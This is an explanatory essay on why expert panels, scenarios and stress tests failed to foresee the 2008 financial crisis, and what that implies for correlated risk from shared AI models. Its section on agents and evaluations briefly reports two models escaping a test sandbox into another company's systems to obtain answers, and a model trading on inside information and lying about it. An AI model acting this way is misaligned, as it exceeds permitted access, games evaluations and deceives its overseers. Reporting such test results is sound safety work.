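# Why systemic crises evade structured foresight, and what that means for AI

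## Systemic crises, foresight methods and AI evaluation: the basic ideas

A systemic crisis is a failure that spreads through a whole system because its parts share exposures or react to one another. The financial crisis of 2008 is the standard modern example. Governments, central banks and firms try to anticipate such failures through structured foresight, which means organised methods such as expert panels, scenarios and stress tests. Before 2008, people using these methods identified many of the financial system's weak points, but no clear warning came. The question of how to foresee systemic crises has returned with artificial intelligence, because banks, companies and public bodies increasingly rely on a small number of models from a few suppliers.

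The International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board defined a systemic event for the G20 governments in their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It is a disruption to the flow of financial services that results from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the wider economy. Large losses alone do not make an event systemic. A collapse in share prices that leads people to spend less may badly hurt the economy, but it is systemic only if it also disrupts financial services, for instance by weakening banks until they cut lending.

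### Triggers and weaknesses

Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, through the 2008 financial crisis. His *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012) distinguishes triggers from vulnerabilities. A trigger is the event that sets off a crisis, and a vulnerability is a standing weakness that spreads and enlarges the damage.

The distinction explains how a crisis popularly blamed on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit, could be so much larger than the losses on those loans. Subprime loans totalled well under $1 trillion in 2007, according to data from the time, and world stock markets sometimes lose more in a day than these loans lost in the whole crisis. The housing bust as a whole erased nearly $7 trillion of paper wealth, but the fall of internet shares a few years earlier had erased more than $8 trillion and brought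 only a short, mild recession. Bernanke's explanation is that many kinds of investors shared the losses on internet shares, while the mortgage losses fell heavily on a few highly indebted institutions at the centre of the system.

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, sorts the weaknesses that underlie systemic crises into five types: short-term borrowing against assets that are hard to sell, common exposures, complex links between institutions, services that have no substitute, and heavy debt. A common exposure exists when many parties depend on the same asset, supplier, model or piece of information. A small event can then trigger a crisis because it affects all of them at once.

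The harm a shock does also depends on when it happens. *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics (Danielsson, 2026), gives the example of a cyber attack on a bank, which would be an expensive nuisance on a calm day but would have made a crisis worse on 1 October 2008.

### The crisis of 2008 in outline

US house prices rose at double-digit annual rates for 27 months in a row and peaked in July 2006, according to *Origins of the Crisis*, a history by the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits. Low interest rates and securitisation both contributed. In securitisation, lenders sold their mortgages to financial firms, which pooled them and sold investors securities funded by the borrowers' monthly payments. This gave lenders money for new loans and less reason to care whether the old ones were repaid.

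While house prices rose, a borrower in trouble could sell the home at a profit or borrow more against it. Once prices peaked, neither option worked well, and defaults climbed. Duca notes in *Subprime Mortgage Crisis* that many of the available measures of loan quality were based on ordinary prime mortgages, so they were of little use for judging the new kinds. New Century Financial, a leading subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007.

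The trouble reached the money markets in August 2007, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*. The first strains appeared in the market for asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured on pools of loans. When investors stopped renewing this debt, the funds that had issued it drew on credit lines from banks. The banks then had to find the cash, which put pressure on short-term funding markets, especially for dollars.

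Leverage and forced selling made this worse. Leverage means buying assets largely with borrowed money. A bank with $100 of assets, funded by $96 of debt and $4 of its owners' money, loses the whole $4 if the assets fall by 4%. Forced selling begins when lenders pull back and a firm has to sell what it can. The sales push prices down, which weakens other holders of similar assets and forces some of them to sell too. Economists call this endogenous risk, because the participants' own reactions produce it. How often this happened in 2008 is less certain than textbook accounts suggest. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, interviewed regulators and market participants, some officials had seen asset sales lead to downward spirals and others generally had not.

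In the spring of 2008, JPMorgan Chase bought the failing investment bank Bear Stearns with the Federal Reserve's help. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September, and the Federal Reserve stepped in to support the insurer AIG a day later. Investors rushed to withdraw their money from money market funds, one of which held Lehman's debt and could no longer repay its customers in full.

International capital flows then fell sharply. Milesi-Ferretti and Tille (2010) calculated in *The Great Retrenchment* that these flows had grown from under 7% of world GDP in 1998 to over 20% in 2007. The slowdown hardly affected emerging economies in the first year of strain. But in the two quarters after Lehman's collapse, investors around the world sold foreign holdings and brought the money home, which economists call a sudden stop. It also hit countries that had no part in American mortgage lending.

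### How the foresight methods work

Expert surveillance is the oldest and least formal method. Economists at institutions such as the IMF study a country's data, talk to its officials, and write up their judgement of its prospects and weak points. The IMF also publishes global reports, including the *World Economic Outlook* and the *Global Financial Stability Report*. The output is prose, usually with a central forecast and a list of risks.

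The Delphi method puts more structure on expert opinion. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the early 1950s. *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (Khodyakov, 2023) lists its four features: anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback to participants, and a statistical summary of the group's answer. The organisers pick a panel and ask it the same questions several times. Between rounds, each expert sees how the others answered and may revise their own answer. The result might be a probability that something happens by a given year, a likely date, or a ranking of problems. RAND describes the resulting consensus as a form of evidence, but that evidence is limited. Anonymity stops panellists from deferring to the most senior person in the room, but it doesn't help if they all learned the same theory.

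A scenario is a detailed account of how events might unfold. Planners choose a few uncertain developments, say a fall in house prices and a loss of short-term funding, and follow the consequences step by step. Some scenarios include numbers for each quarter, but many have no probability attached. Planners use them to make people think through situations they would otherwise skip.

In a stress test, regulators specify a shock, calculate what an institution would lose, and compare the loss with its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. For example, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two giant government-sponsored buyers of American mortgages, had to hold enough capital to survive a large simulated drop in house prices, according to a former Freddie Mac employee writing for the Mercatus Center. A stress test produces a figure for the remaining capital, and often a pass or a fail.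 The result depends on the shock the regulators chose and on which reactions they included in the calculation.

To build an early-warning model, a statistician collects past crises, looks for indicators that moved beforehand, such as rapid credit growth, and estimates how likely a crisis is when those indicators reach a given level. Someone must then decide how high that probability must be to trigger a warning. Lowering the threshold catches more crises but produces more false alarms. Danielsson adds that if many firms act on early, noisy signals, they may all exit their positions at the same time, in which case the warning helps cause the crisis.

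Forecasting tournaments use many competing forecasters instead of a single model. The forecasters are people or, more recently, machines. The organisers write questions with a deadline and a clear test of what counts as yes. Each forecaster gives a probability, and the organisers score it once the answer is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 90% scores 0.01. Organisers can also combine the forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with good records. But a tournament produces probabilities only for events that somebody thought to ask about.

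### The four steps of a warning

A useful warning requires naming a risk, estimating its size, linking it to other risks, and acting on it. Foresight can fail at any of these four steps, and people easily mistake success at one step for success overall.

The economists Karl Case and Robert Shiller named one risk in 2003 in their paper "Is There a Bubble in the Housing Market?" According to the FDIC, people were still arguing over the answer in 2007. Adding up the subprime loans and likely defaults gave potential losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which was large for lenders but modest for world markets. Only the linking step would have shown why those losses mattered, by tracing them to highly leveraged banks that had to renew their borrowing every few days or weeks. Danielsson argues more generally, in discussing current worries over AI, that a list of triggers is not an analysis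 of systemic risk.

Acting is a separate step because people can know of a weakness and not fix it. Bernanke said that regulators had recognised in some cases that large firms could not add up their own exposures, but did not press them hard enough to fix the problem. According to evidence from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2011), the IMF failed in several of these ways at once.

### Foundation models, agents and evaluations

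Modern AI models are very large statistical models. Developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Its output is best understood as an informed guess and may differ when a user repeats the question. A foundation model is a large model of this kind, trained on broad data, that many firms use to build their own products. A bank might take one, train it a little further on the bank's own documents, and use it to answer customers or assess loans. Cecchetti and colleagues note that thousands of companies use AI that traces back to a very small number of providers. Products that seem unrelated to their users can therefore run on the same model.

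An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. For example, an agent with access to an investment account can place trades, check the result and trade again, whereas a chatbot might explain how to rebalance the portfolio. What an agent can do depends on the model and on the tools, data and permissions people give it. Danielsson illustrates this with a test of hacking ability at OpenAI in July 2026, in which two models broke out of their closed environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get the test's answers.

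Developers and outside testers examine models mainly through single-model evaluations, in which they set one model tasks and score its abilities or conduct, usually before release. In one controlled study, for example, researchers told a model to obey securities law and to maximise profits, and it traded on inside information and then lied about it. Such a test can expose dangerous behaviour in one model, but finding out what happens when a thousand firms run that model at the same time requires a system-wide test, which examines the combined behaviour of many institutions or models. Bank supervision had the same gap before 2008, because supervisors concentrated on the soundness of each institution and, in most advanced economies, nobody had the authority to limit risks from the institutions' collective behaviour.

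### Acting alike and copying

Many investors may sell at once because their behaviour is correlated or because they are herding. Correlated behaviour is acting alike because of shared training, data or inputs, whether or not anyone copies anyone else. Herding is following the observed actions of others, sometimes against one's own information. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) call the first "spurious" herding and the second "intentional" herding, and distinguish them by whether an investor would have made the same choice without knowing what others did. If interest rates jump and a thousand funds sell shares, each for its own reasons, their behaviour is correlated but they have not herded.

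Copying can lead a whole group to the wrong choice even when every member reasons well. Suppose an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each investor has a private hint that is right 55% of the time. Angela decides first and follows her hint. Bob sees her choice. If his hint agrees, he does the same; if it disagrees, the two hints cancel and he flips a coin. Now suppose both have invested, and Claire's hint is that the investment is bad. Her hint cancels Angela's, but Bob's choice still makes the investment about 52% likely to be good, so she invests anyway. She would have invested whatever her hint was, so the next person learns nothing from her choice, is in the same position, and invests too. Everyone after that does the same, so their choices reveal nothing about their private hints.

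Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that such a cascade has begun by the fourth investor with a probability above 93%, and that with hints this weak it settles on the wrong choice about 43% of the time. One person who ignored everybody else would be wrong 45% of the time, so even a large crowd does barely better than one person deciding alone. They acknowledge that the model describes share and bond markets poorly, because it assumes that the price stays fixed however many people buy. A little new public information can also break a cascade.

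Correlated behaviour has no similar mechanism to break it up. Bikhchandani and Sharma regard it as efficient because everyone is responding sensibly to the same facts, but that holds only while the shared facts or model are right. If many banks use the same flawed model, they can all fail together even if none of them looks at what the others are doing.

Market records seldom show which of the two has occurred. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) observes that earlier empirical work looked for clusters of similar trades and called them herding, although a common reaction to a public announcement produces the same pattern. Writers on AI often fail to distinguish the terms as well. Cecchetti and colleagues, for example, describe the effect of similar models as a form of herding, although "correlated behaviour" is more exact.

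AI agents can end up acting alike in two ways, both described by Danielsson. Institutions that run the same model can see the same danger at the same moment and sell together. Agents can also react to one another through prices: one withdraws from a market, the price moves, and the others read the move as information and follow. Hiding each agent's trades, and the price moves they cause, from the other agents would stop the second process but not the first. An experimenter can do that in a simulated market, but a supervisor cannot do it in a real one.

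## What inquiries found about expert warnings before 2008

After the crisis, several institutions and academics reviewed the records to see what experts had known and said. The most detailed of these inquiries is the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), which covers 2004 to 2007. The IMF is a useful case because warning countries about risks was part of its job. The evaluators asked whether IMF staff had identified the weaknesses that left the financial system fragile and told member countries about them, not whether staff had predicted the crisis or its date.

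The review covered 40 economies. The evaluators read internal and published documents and interviewed IMF staff, board members, government officials, private financiers and people at other international bodies. They then checked the sources against one another, accepting findings on which independent sources agreed and dropping outlying views unless they could find more support for them. This protects against one aggrieved former employee but not against an error that all the witnesses share, such as a belief in 2010 that the signs had been obvious in 2006.

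### Risks that IMF staff named but did not size

IMF staff identified many of the right risks. In 2005 the *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF's twice-yearly review of financial markets, warned that a shortage of liquidity, meaning ready cash and willing buyers, had been a major "blind spot". It also noted that investors were accepting very little extra return for taking risks, and that complex instruments built on borrowed money were spreading. In 2004 the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's main growth forecast, had expressed concern about house prices, chiefly in Britain, Australia, Ireland and Spain. In 2006 a member of the Executive Board, which represents the member countries, suggested that banks might still carry credit risk they appeared to have passed on.

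But the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that IMF staff wrote about these dangers in general terms and seldom estimated how much money was at stake. In April 2006 staff argued that a slowing housing market would probably do little harm to the financial system, because few borrowers had defaulted in the past and securitisation had spread the risk. Their annual review of the United States did not analyse subprime loans until July 2007, more than six months after the trouble had surfaced. Officials in member countries complained of a "laundry list of warnings" with no probabilities and no sense of urgency. Many had read only the executive summaries, which were cheerful in tone. As late as April 2007, the IMF's headline forecast was continued strong growth, with lower risks than six months before.

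In April 2008, IMF staff used existing data to make a rough estimate that losses in the financial sector could reach $1 trillion. Senior officials in some advanced economies called the figure alarmist.

Staff also used a mild tone when they briefed the Board in strict confidence. In the evaluators' chart of the concerns raised at those briefings from 2004 to 2008, oil prices appear 15 times, the housing market 11 times, subprime mortgages and credit quality four times, and credit derivatives once.

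### Connections that nobody made

The IMF did warn loudly and repeatedly about one risk, global imbalances. The United States was importing far more than it exported and borrowing the difference from abroad. IMF staff feared that foreign lenders would suddenly withdraw their money, which would make the dollar plunge and push up interest rates. When the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety and world interest rates fell to new lows.

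The evaluators agreed that the imbalances mattered, but they criticized staff for treating them as a currency problem and not asking how the borrowed money was affecting the financial system. Capital flowing into the United States helped hold down interest rates and raise asset prices. Investors looking for better returns then bought riskier assets, and much of that risk built up in large financial institutions. Staff had most of these facts, but in different documents. Similarly, in Britain they considered how a fall in house prices would affect consumer spending but not how it would affect the banks.

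Part of the reason was how the IMF organised its work. Some departments dealt with individual countries, and others wrote the global reports. In a survey, almost half of the respondents in the country departments said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*, most often because they learned little from it about the country they worked on. Departments usually commented on each other's drafts too late to change much.

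The IMF also had a tool for finding countries at risk of a crisis, but did not use it on the countries where this crisis began. Staff launched the Vulnerability Exercise in 2001, after a series of crises in emerging markets, and applied it only to those markets. It worked well for them. Based on data from September 2007, it rated every emerging market that later asked for an IMF programme as medium or highly vulnerable. As early as 2003–04, some senior staff and Board members had suggested adding advanced economies. The evaluators could not establish exactly why this was not done, though some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments about it.

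In 2009 IMF staff ran a new version of their crisis-risk assessment, designed for advanced economies, on data available in 2006. It rated the United States, Britain and Iceland at high risk of a financial crisis in 2007. This is some evidence that better use of existing information would have helped, but staff designed the new version after learning which countries got into trouble, so it was bound to do well on them.

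### Warnings without follow-up

Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, gave the best-known early warning at a Federal Reserve conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, he argued that the pay of investment managers increasingly rewarded risk-taking, and that low interest rates made this worse. He also pointed to the very fast growth of the market in credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. He warned that if confidence failed, banks might stop lending to one another, and a full liquidity crisis could follow.

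Two years before the money markets seized up, Rajan identified the risk and described how its parts were connected. The IMF put his speech on its website and he repeated the argument elsewhere, but it did not influence the IMF's work programme or main reports. When the evaluators asked why, most people said that colleagues had thought the event improbable because they saw financial markets as stable. Others said that some at the IMF resented Rajan taking the lead on financial matters.

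The fact that a crisis was unlikely was a weak reason to do nothing. Rajan had described a "low probability but highly costly downturn", and a 5% chance of losing $10 trillion is as bad, on average, as a certain loss of $500 billion. But this argument again depends on somebody having estimated the size of the loss.

A team of the IMF's own financial experts came closer still in a background paper for talks on global imbalances in 2006–07. They observed that banks in several countries were heavily exposed to American mortgages through the securities they held. They warned that because nobody knew where the risk had ended up, hidden concentrations of it could spread losses from one institution to the next. They acknowledged that their analysis of the banks left out the effects of a worldwide market breakdown, and recommended that the talks consider those effects. The IMF did not follow up on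 these concerns. A proposed second round of talks, on the financial sector, did not get enough support from the countries involved.

The US government also turned down repeated requests between 2004 and 2007 for a full IMF assessment of its financial system. The evaluators regretted this but doubted that an assessment would have found much. IMF assessments of other advanced countries had been reassuring, partly because their stress tests missed funding shortages and knock-on effects.

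Such an assessment did not help Iceland. Its banks had grown from about 100% of national output in 2003 to almost 1,000%. In their 2007 review, IMF staff noted the banks' size but did not treat it as urgent. They worried instead about an overheating economy, and called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". One Board member objected that Iceland was operating like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. The objection changed nothing, and for about six months afterwards the IMF had no mission chief for Iceland.

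In August 2008 the IMF issued two documents on Iceland. One described the banks as resilient, based on stress tests, while the other warned of severe financial strain. The country's three largest banks collapsed that October.

By the summer of 2008, the IMF had more information, but its warnings were no clearer. Its managers said publicly that the United States had avoided a hard landing and that the worst news was over. At a confidential session in July, the Board was told that the risk of an extreme financial event had "eased", though many staff were still worried. The session took place three months after the $1 trillion estimate and two months before Lehman Brothers failed.

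### The Federal Reserve and the British Academy

The Federal Reserve also failed to foresee the crisis, although it was far closer to the markets than the IMF. In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) studied transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Their earlier working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, describes their method. They applied topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to transcripts of meetings from 2000 to 2008, and read passages closely to check the results.

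Members discussed housing, subprime lending and mortgage-backed securities at the meetings, but as separate subjects. They never connected them to explain how foreclosures could bring down banks, and they showed surprisingly little sense of a meltdown even after Lehman failed. Fligstein and colleagues attribute this to macroeconomic theory, which members mainly used to make sense of the economy and which gave finance a small part. They also found that members tended to interpret uncomfortable facts favourably.

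The separation of topics is good evidence that members failed to connect them, though a fixed agenda would have produced some separation whatever the members believed. The explanation based on economic theory also has support. In 2009 Olivier Blanchard, by then the IMF's chief economist, wrote that until recently he had thought financial intermediation relatively unimportant for economic fluctuations. But people with a shared training in economics did not all miss the problem to the same degree. Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts* identifies five people who broadly understood the situation, including William Dudley of the New York Fed and Janet Yellen, then at San Francisco.

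In *The Federal Reserve in the Run-Up to the 2008 Financial Crisis*, Golub, Kaya and Reay used the same transcripts and many other documents to study what the Fed knew. In a summary on the economics site VoxEU, they report that very few of the Fed's publications dealt with systemic risk. As one test, they checked how often the documents mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, leading the New York Fed to arrange a rescue. Over the next decade, the fund appeared in 12 of 14,253 documents.

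Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics in November 2008 why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences, held a forum in June 2009, which Besley and Hennessy (2009) summarised in a letter to her, *The Global Financial Crisis*. They called the failure to foresee the crisis "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people", concluding that experts may have been right to see each risk as small, while the risk to the whole system was vast.

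The letter reports a discussion rather than the result of an investigation. The journalist Brittan (2009) wrote in *Economists Shuffle the Deckchairs* that he was on the list of attendees and had to dissociate himself from the letter's views. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson organised a reply, *Letter to the Queen*, from colleagues who found the explanation inadequate. The Progressive Economics Forum's *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009) was more pointed, blaming an arrogant and closed-minded profession that required its members to conform.

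A second forum that December produced a more practical account. Besley and Hennessy quoted the view that the Bank of England had concentrated on monetary policy and cut back its work on financial stability, while the Financial Services Authority had spent much of the decade on how firms conducted their business. On this view, the Treasury should have connected the two institutions' work but had not. If that is right, no British institution was doing this job, and more imaginative experts in the same posts might not have done it either.

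### A risk survey that ranked the danger first

The World Economic Forum's yearly survey of global risks is the clearest case of experts ranking a danger highly without producing a useful warning. In January 2007, the Forum's panel ranked a collapse in asset prices first for impact and fifth for likelihood, according to the Forum's *How have global risks evolved?* (2015). The breakdown of critical information systems ranked first for likelihood. In the 2008 edition, a collapse in asset prices ranked first for both impact and likelihood.

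According to TerraDaily, a news site that covered the 2007 edition, the panel put the chance of a collapse at the lower end of a range from 10% to 20%, and the cost at more than $1 trillion. The panel considered an oil shock and a sharp slowdown in China more likely but less costly.

The panel did better than the IMF at naming the risk and estimating its size, but its definition of the risk was a problem. The Society of Actuaries' *Glossary of Risks* (2011), which updates the Forum's list for a later survey, defines it as a collapse in the value of personal assets, such as housing and shares, that fuels a recession. The fall of internet shares in 2000 would nearly have met this definition, which doesn't mention banks, short-term funding or forced sales.

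The top ranking in 2008 deserves less credit than the 2007 one. The Forum and its partners gathered views from more than 100 business leaders, officials and academics throughout 2007, according to an announcement by Swiss Re, one of the partners (*2008*, 2008). By the end of that year, New Century had failed and the money markets had been under strain for months.

### Competing explanations

The IMF evaluators put much of the blame on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group of similar people to leave its basic assumptions unchallenged. IMF economists believed that markets would discipline financial firms and that a major crisis was unlikely in a large advanced economy. The evaluators' outside advisers, mostly former central bankers and senior officials, were more critical. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Summary of Views of the Advisory Group* (2010) describes "complete intellectual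 capture" by the authorities of the United States and other advanced countries.

IMF staff replied that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had probably considered contrarian views and had wrongly judged the mainstream evidence stronger. They added that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had also missed the crisis, while the people the evaluators praised for foresight were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. This counts against the view that a more varied staff would have been enough to foresee the crisis.

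People at the IMF also dissented. A Board member warned in the spring of 2005 of "the calm before the storm", and in 2006 most of the staff who reviewed the draft *Global Financial Stability Report* doubted its claim that financial innovation had made banks more resilient. These doubts did not reach the headline message, and here incentives are a better explanation. Several senior staff told the evaluators that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Nobody suffered for an assessment that agreed with the prevailing view and turned out to be wrong. These statements were made after a public failure by people with some reason to blame their managers, but the IMF Independent Evaluation Office lists reviews going back to 1995 in which outsiders and insiders had made similar complaints.

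The effect of political pressure is harder to separate from the effect of what staff believed. Staff reported no open pressure from Washington to change their reviews of the United States, but said the governments of some other large advanced economies had pressed them to soften criticism. Many censored themselves, and one said, "you're owned by these governments."

The same IMF unit covered Ireland and Britain, which allows a rough comparison. Staff raised risks in Ireland, including the banks' exposure to an overheated property market, that they did not discuss in Britain. They may have been deferring to a more powerful member, or they may have sincerely trusted British regulators. Ireland also received a reassuring assessment in 2006, which weakens the contrast.

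The confidential records from the IMF and the Federal Reserve count against deliberate concealment. If officials had seen the crisis coming and kept quiet, their private discussions should have been gloomier than their public statements, but at both institutions they largely were not.

Finance professionals' decisions about their own homes offer a different kind of evidence. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, compared the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in securitisation with those of lawyers and of stock analysts who did not cover housing. Managers who knew that a crash was coming should have sold their homes or at least put off buying larger ones. On average, the managers in the study did neither, and some groups of them increased their exposure to housing during the boom.

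This is hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders, at least at that level of seniority, knowingly sold bad loans to everyone else. It doesn't fully rule out incentives as a cause. People move house for many reasons, and someone whose bonus depends on rising house prices may honestly come to believe that prices will rise.

The IMF's evaluators and staff disagreed most openly about how far a lack of data explained the IMF's failure to warn of the crisis. The evaluators did not consider this the main reason, because staff had ignored or misread much of the data they had, including figures on credit growth and debt. Staff had also raised alarms about emerging markets with less information, the evaluators argued. Staff replied that supervisors had withheld data on major banks, and that without it nobody could tell whether securitisation was spreading risk or concentrating it. Many Board members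 agreed with the staff.

Both can be right about different steps. The $1 trillion estimate suggests that staff could have estimated the size of the losses earlier, but tracing them to particular banks required records they did not have. Even the Federal Reserve lacked some of these records in 2008. The Levy Institute (2024), an American economics research body, found from the transcripts that the Federal Reserve sometimes learned what collateral it had accepted only after making the loan. One committee member, Richard Fisher, spoke of "almost lending blind".

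Honest mistakes seem to have been very widespread, and they best explain why experts misjudged the size of the risks and missed the links between them. Career concerns and deference to powerful governments better explain why the doubts that did exist had little effect. The evaluators themselves say that the relative weight of these causes is subjective.

### The people who did warn

Some people outside these institutions gave clear warnings. The economist Dirk Bezemer collected them in *"No One Saw This Coming"* (2009). He included only people who had publicly predicted a property crash, explained their reasoning, linked the crash to a wider recession and given some idea of the timing. Twelve qualified: Dean Baker, Wynne Godley, Fred Harrison, Michael Hudson, Eric Janszen, Steve Keen, Jakob Brøchner Madsen, Jens Kjaer Sørensen, Kurt Richebächer, Nouriel Roubini, Peter Schiff and Robert Shiller.

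Bezemer argued that many of them followed the build-up of debt and the flow of money between households, firms and banks, much as an accountant would, whereas the standard forecasting models of the time largely left these out. This agrees with the IMF evaluation, in which one senior staff member called balance-sheet analysis "the missing link".

Bezemer chose these people after the crisis, so some of them may have been right by chance. Suppose 1,000 commentators each have a 2% chance of predicting a crash in any given year, regardless of the facts. When a crash comes, about 20 of them will have just predicted it, and most will be able to give reasons. Bezemer required a published argument, which excludes bare guesses but not someone who predicts disaster every year with a good argument each time. To exclude such people, he would have needed data on everyone who used the same methods, including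 all the crises they predicted that never happened.

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that the professional forecasters in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who were best at predicting extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall.

The official inquiries have the same weakness. Investigators knew which of the many risks in the old documents had come true, and searched for those. They could show that a 2005 warning about liquidity was correct, but not how a reader at the time should have picked it out from the warnings about oil, inflation and avian flu. They also could not tell whether governments would have acted on a clear warning, or whether acting would have prevented the crisis.

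The evaluators wanted the IMF to err more often on the side of emphasising risks. Staff objected that this would encourage routine lists of dangers and more false alarms, until governments stopped listening. The IMF's own record gives this objection some support. The IMF had spent years urging governments to prepare for a collapse of the dollar, and several took part in the talks it organised on the subject.

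## How scenarios, stress tests and crisis indicators performed

Several researchers have reduced the problem of hindsight by re-running the forecasting tools on pre-crisis data and comparing the results with what happened. Some banks had estimated quite accurately how a fall in house prices would affect subprime mortgages, but thought such a fall very unlikely. The official stress tests were too mild, and one relied on a model that its operators had never updated.

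### House-price scenarios at Lehman Brothers and other banks

In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers published a report on how securities backed by that year's subprime mortgages would perform under five scenarios for house prices. They gave each scenario a probability and calculated the total loss as a share of the money originally lent. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) examined the report together with reports from four other large banks. The paper disguises the banks' names, and Lehman appears as "Bank B".

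| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | Up 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

House prices fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario. Lehman's figure of 17.1% was close to the losses implied in 2008 for comparable securities, which were between 17% and 22%, depending on the assumptions.

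The probabilities made this figure easy to overlook. Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of about 6.0%, hardly more than in the base scenario. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from the base scenario to the meltdown would have raised the expected loss to 8.3%. Even the base scenario was optimistic by historical standards. The economist Robert Shiller had calculated that American house prices rose by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004.

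Gerardi and colleagues split the forecasting problem into two parts:

df/dt = (df/dp) × (dp/dt)

Here f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The growth in foreclosures equals their sensitivity to house prices multiplied by the change in house prices. Investors could have been wrong about the sensitivity, the price change or both.

To find out whether analysts could have known how sensitive foreclosures were to house prices, Gerardi and colleagues fitted standard models of mortgage default to data up to 2004 and then gave them the house prices of later years. The models forecast a large rise in foreclosures from 2007, although often a smaller one than occurred. Subprime lending was so new that the data contained almost no falling prices, but prices had risen much faster in some places than in others, so analysts could still estimate their effect. In a JPMorgan report of April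 2006, 20% of subprime borrowers in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen by 6% since they took out their loans, were behind on their payments. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen by 88%, the figure was 2%. Anyone who had extended JPMorgan's estimates to a 20% fall in prices would have predicted that 35% of borrowers would be behind by May 2008, compared with an actual figure of 39%.

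The usual data were misleading because they counted a struggling borrower's old loan as a success when it was refinanced, even if the same person later defaulted on the new one. Records from Massachusetts followed each homeowner through successive loans and also covered a period of falling house prices. They gave more accurate results, but as far as Gerardi and colleagues could tell, the industry made little use of them.

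The credit rating agency Standard & Poor's did misjudge how sensitive losses were to house prices. In September 2005 it tested a severe scenario in which prices fell over two years by 30% for half the loans and by 10% for the other half. It predicted losses of 5.8% and no downgrades of securities rated investment grade, the safer part of the market. Analysts at one of the five banks, "Bank A", ran the same scenario and calculated losses more than twice as high. They warned that the agency's numbers greatly understated the risk. But they also considered a national fall in house prices a remote possibility, because prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972, so they too remained optimistic about subprime mortgages.

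Bank A's analysts also came close to linking the mortgage losses to wider trouble. In October 2005 they noted that a credit downgrade alone could be disastrous for investors who had to value their holdings at market prices, even if the borrowers kept paying. This is roughly what happened in the summer of 2007. But the passage was short and appeared in a report about other things, and Gerardi and colleagues found no report from 2005 or 2006 that described the whole sequence.

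Optimism about house prices also lasted well into the decline. JPMorgan's regular updates reported "stabilization" in December 2006 and in each of the next three updates. In September 2007 JPMorgan judged that prices were near the bottom, and the title of its next update began "UGLY!"

Deborah Lucas, an economist who commented on the study, agreed that many people in the market probably understood how sensitive foreclosures were to prices. She was less convinced that investors had sincerely dismissed the risk of a crash, because published research reports are weak evidence of what investors believed. She concluded from various financial indicators that many investors must have known large losses were possible but had no incentive to avoid them. However, securitisation managers risked their own money on rising prices when they bought homes, which suggests that their optimism was sincere. Both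 explanations may be true of different people. In either case, the scenarios were good enough to show the danger.

### The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), had stress-tested them every quarter since 2002. In 2002, three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that if the companies met the test's standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". On the figures reported at the time, both companies passed comfortably in all 24 quarters. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control. The Treasury eventually paid $187.5 billion to support them.

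Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the part of the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO took the mortgages on the companies' books, assumed a ten-year path for house prices and interest rates, and used a statistical model to predict how many borrowers would default or repay early. It then subtracted the losses from the fees the companies earned for guaranteeing loans. A company had to hold enough capital to survive the ten years, plus 30% to cover problems in its management and operations.

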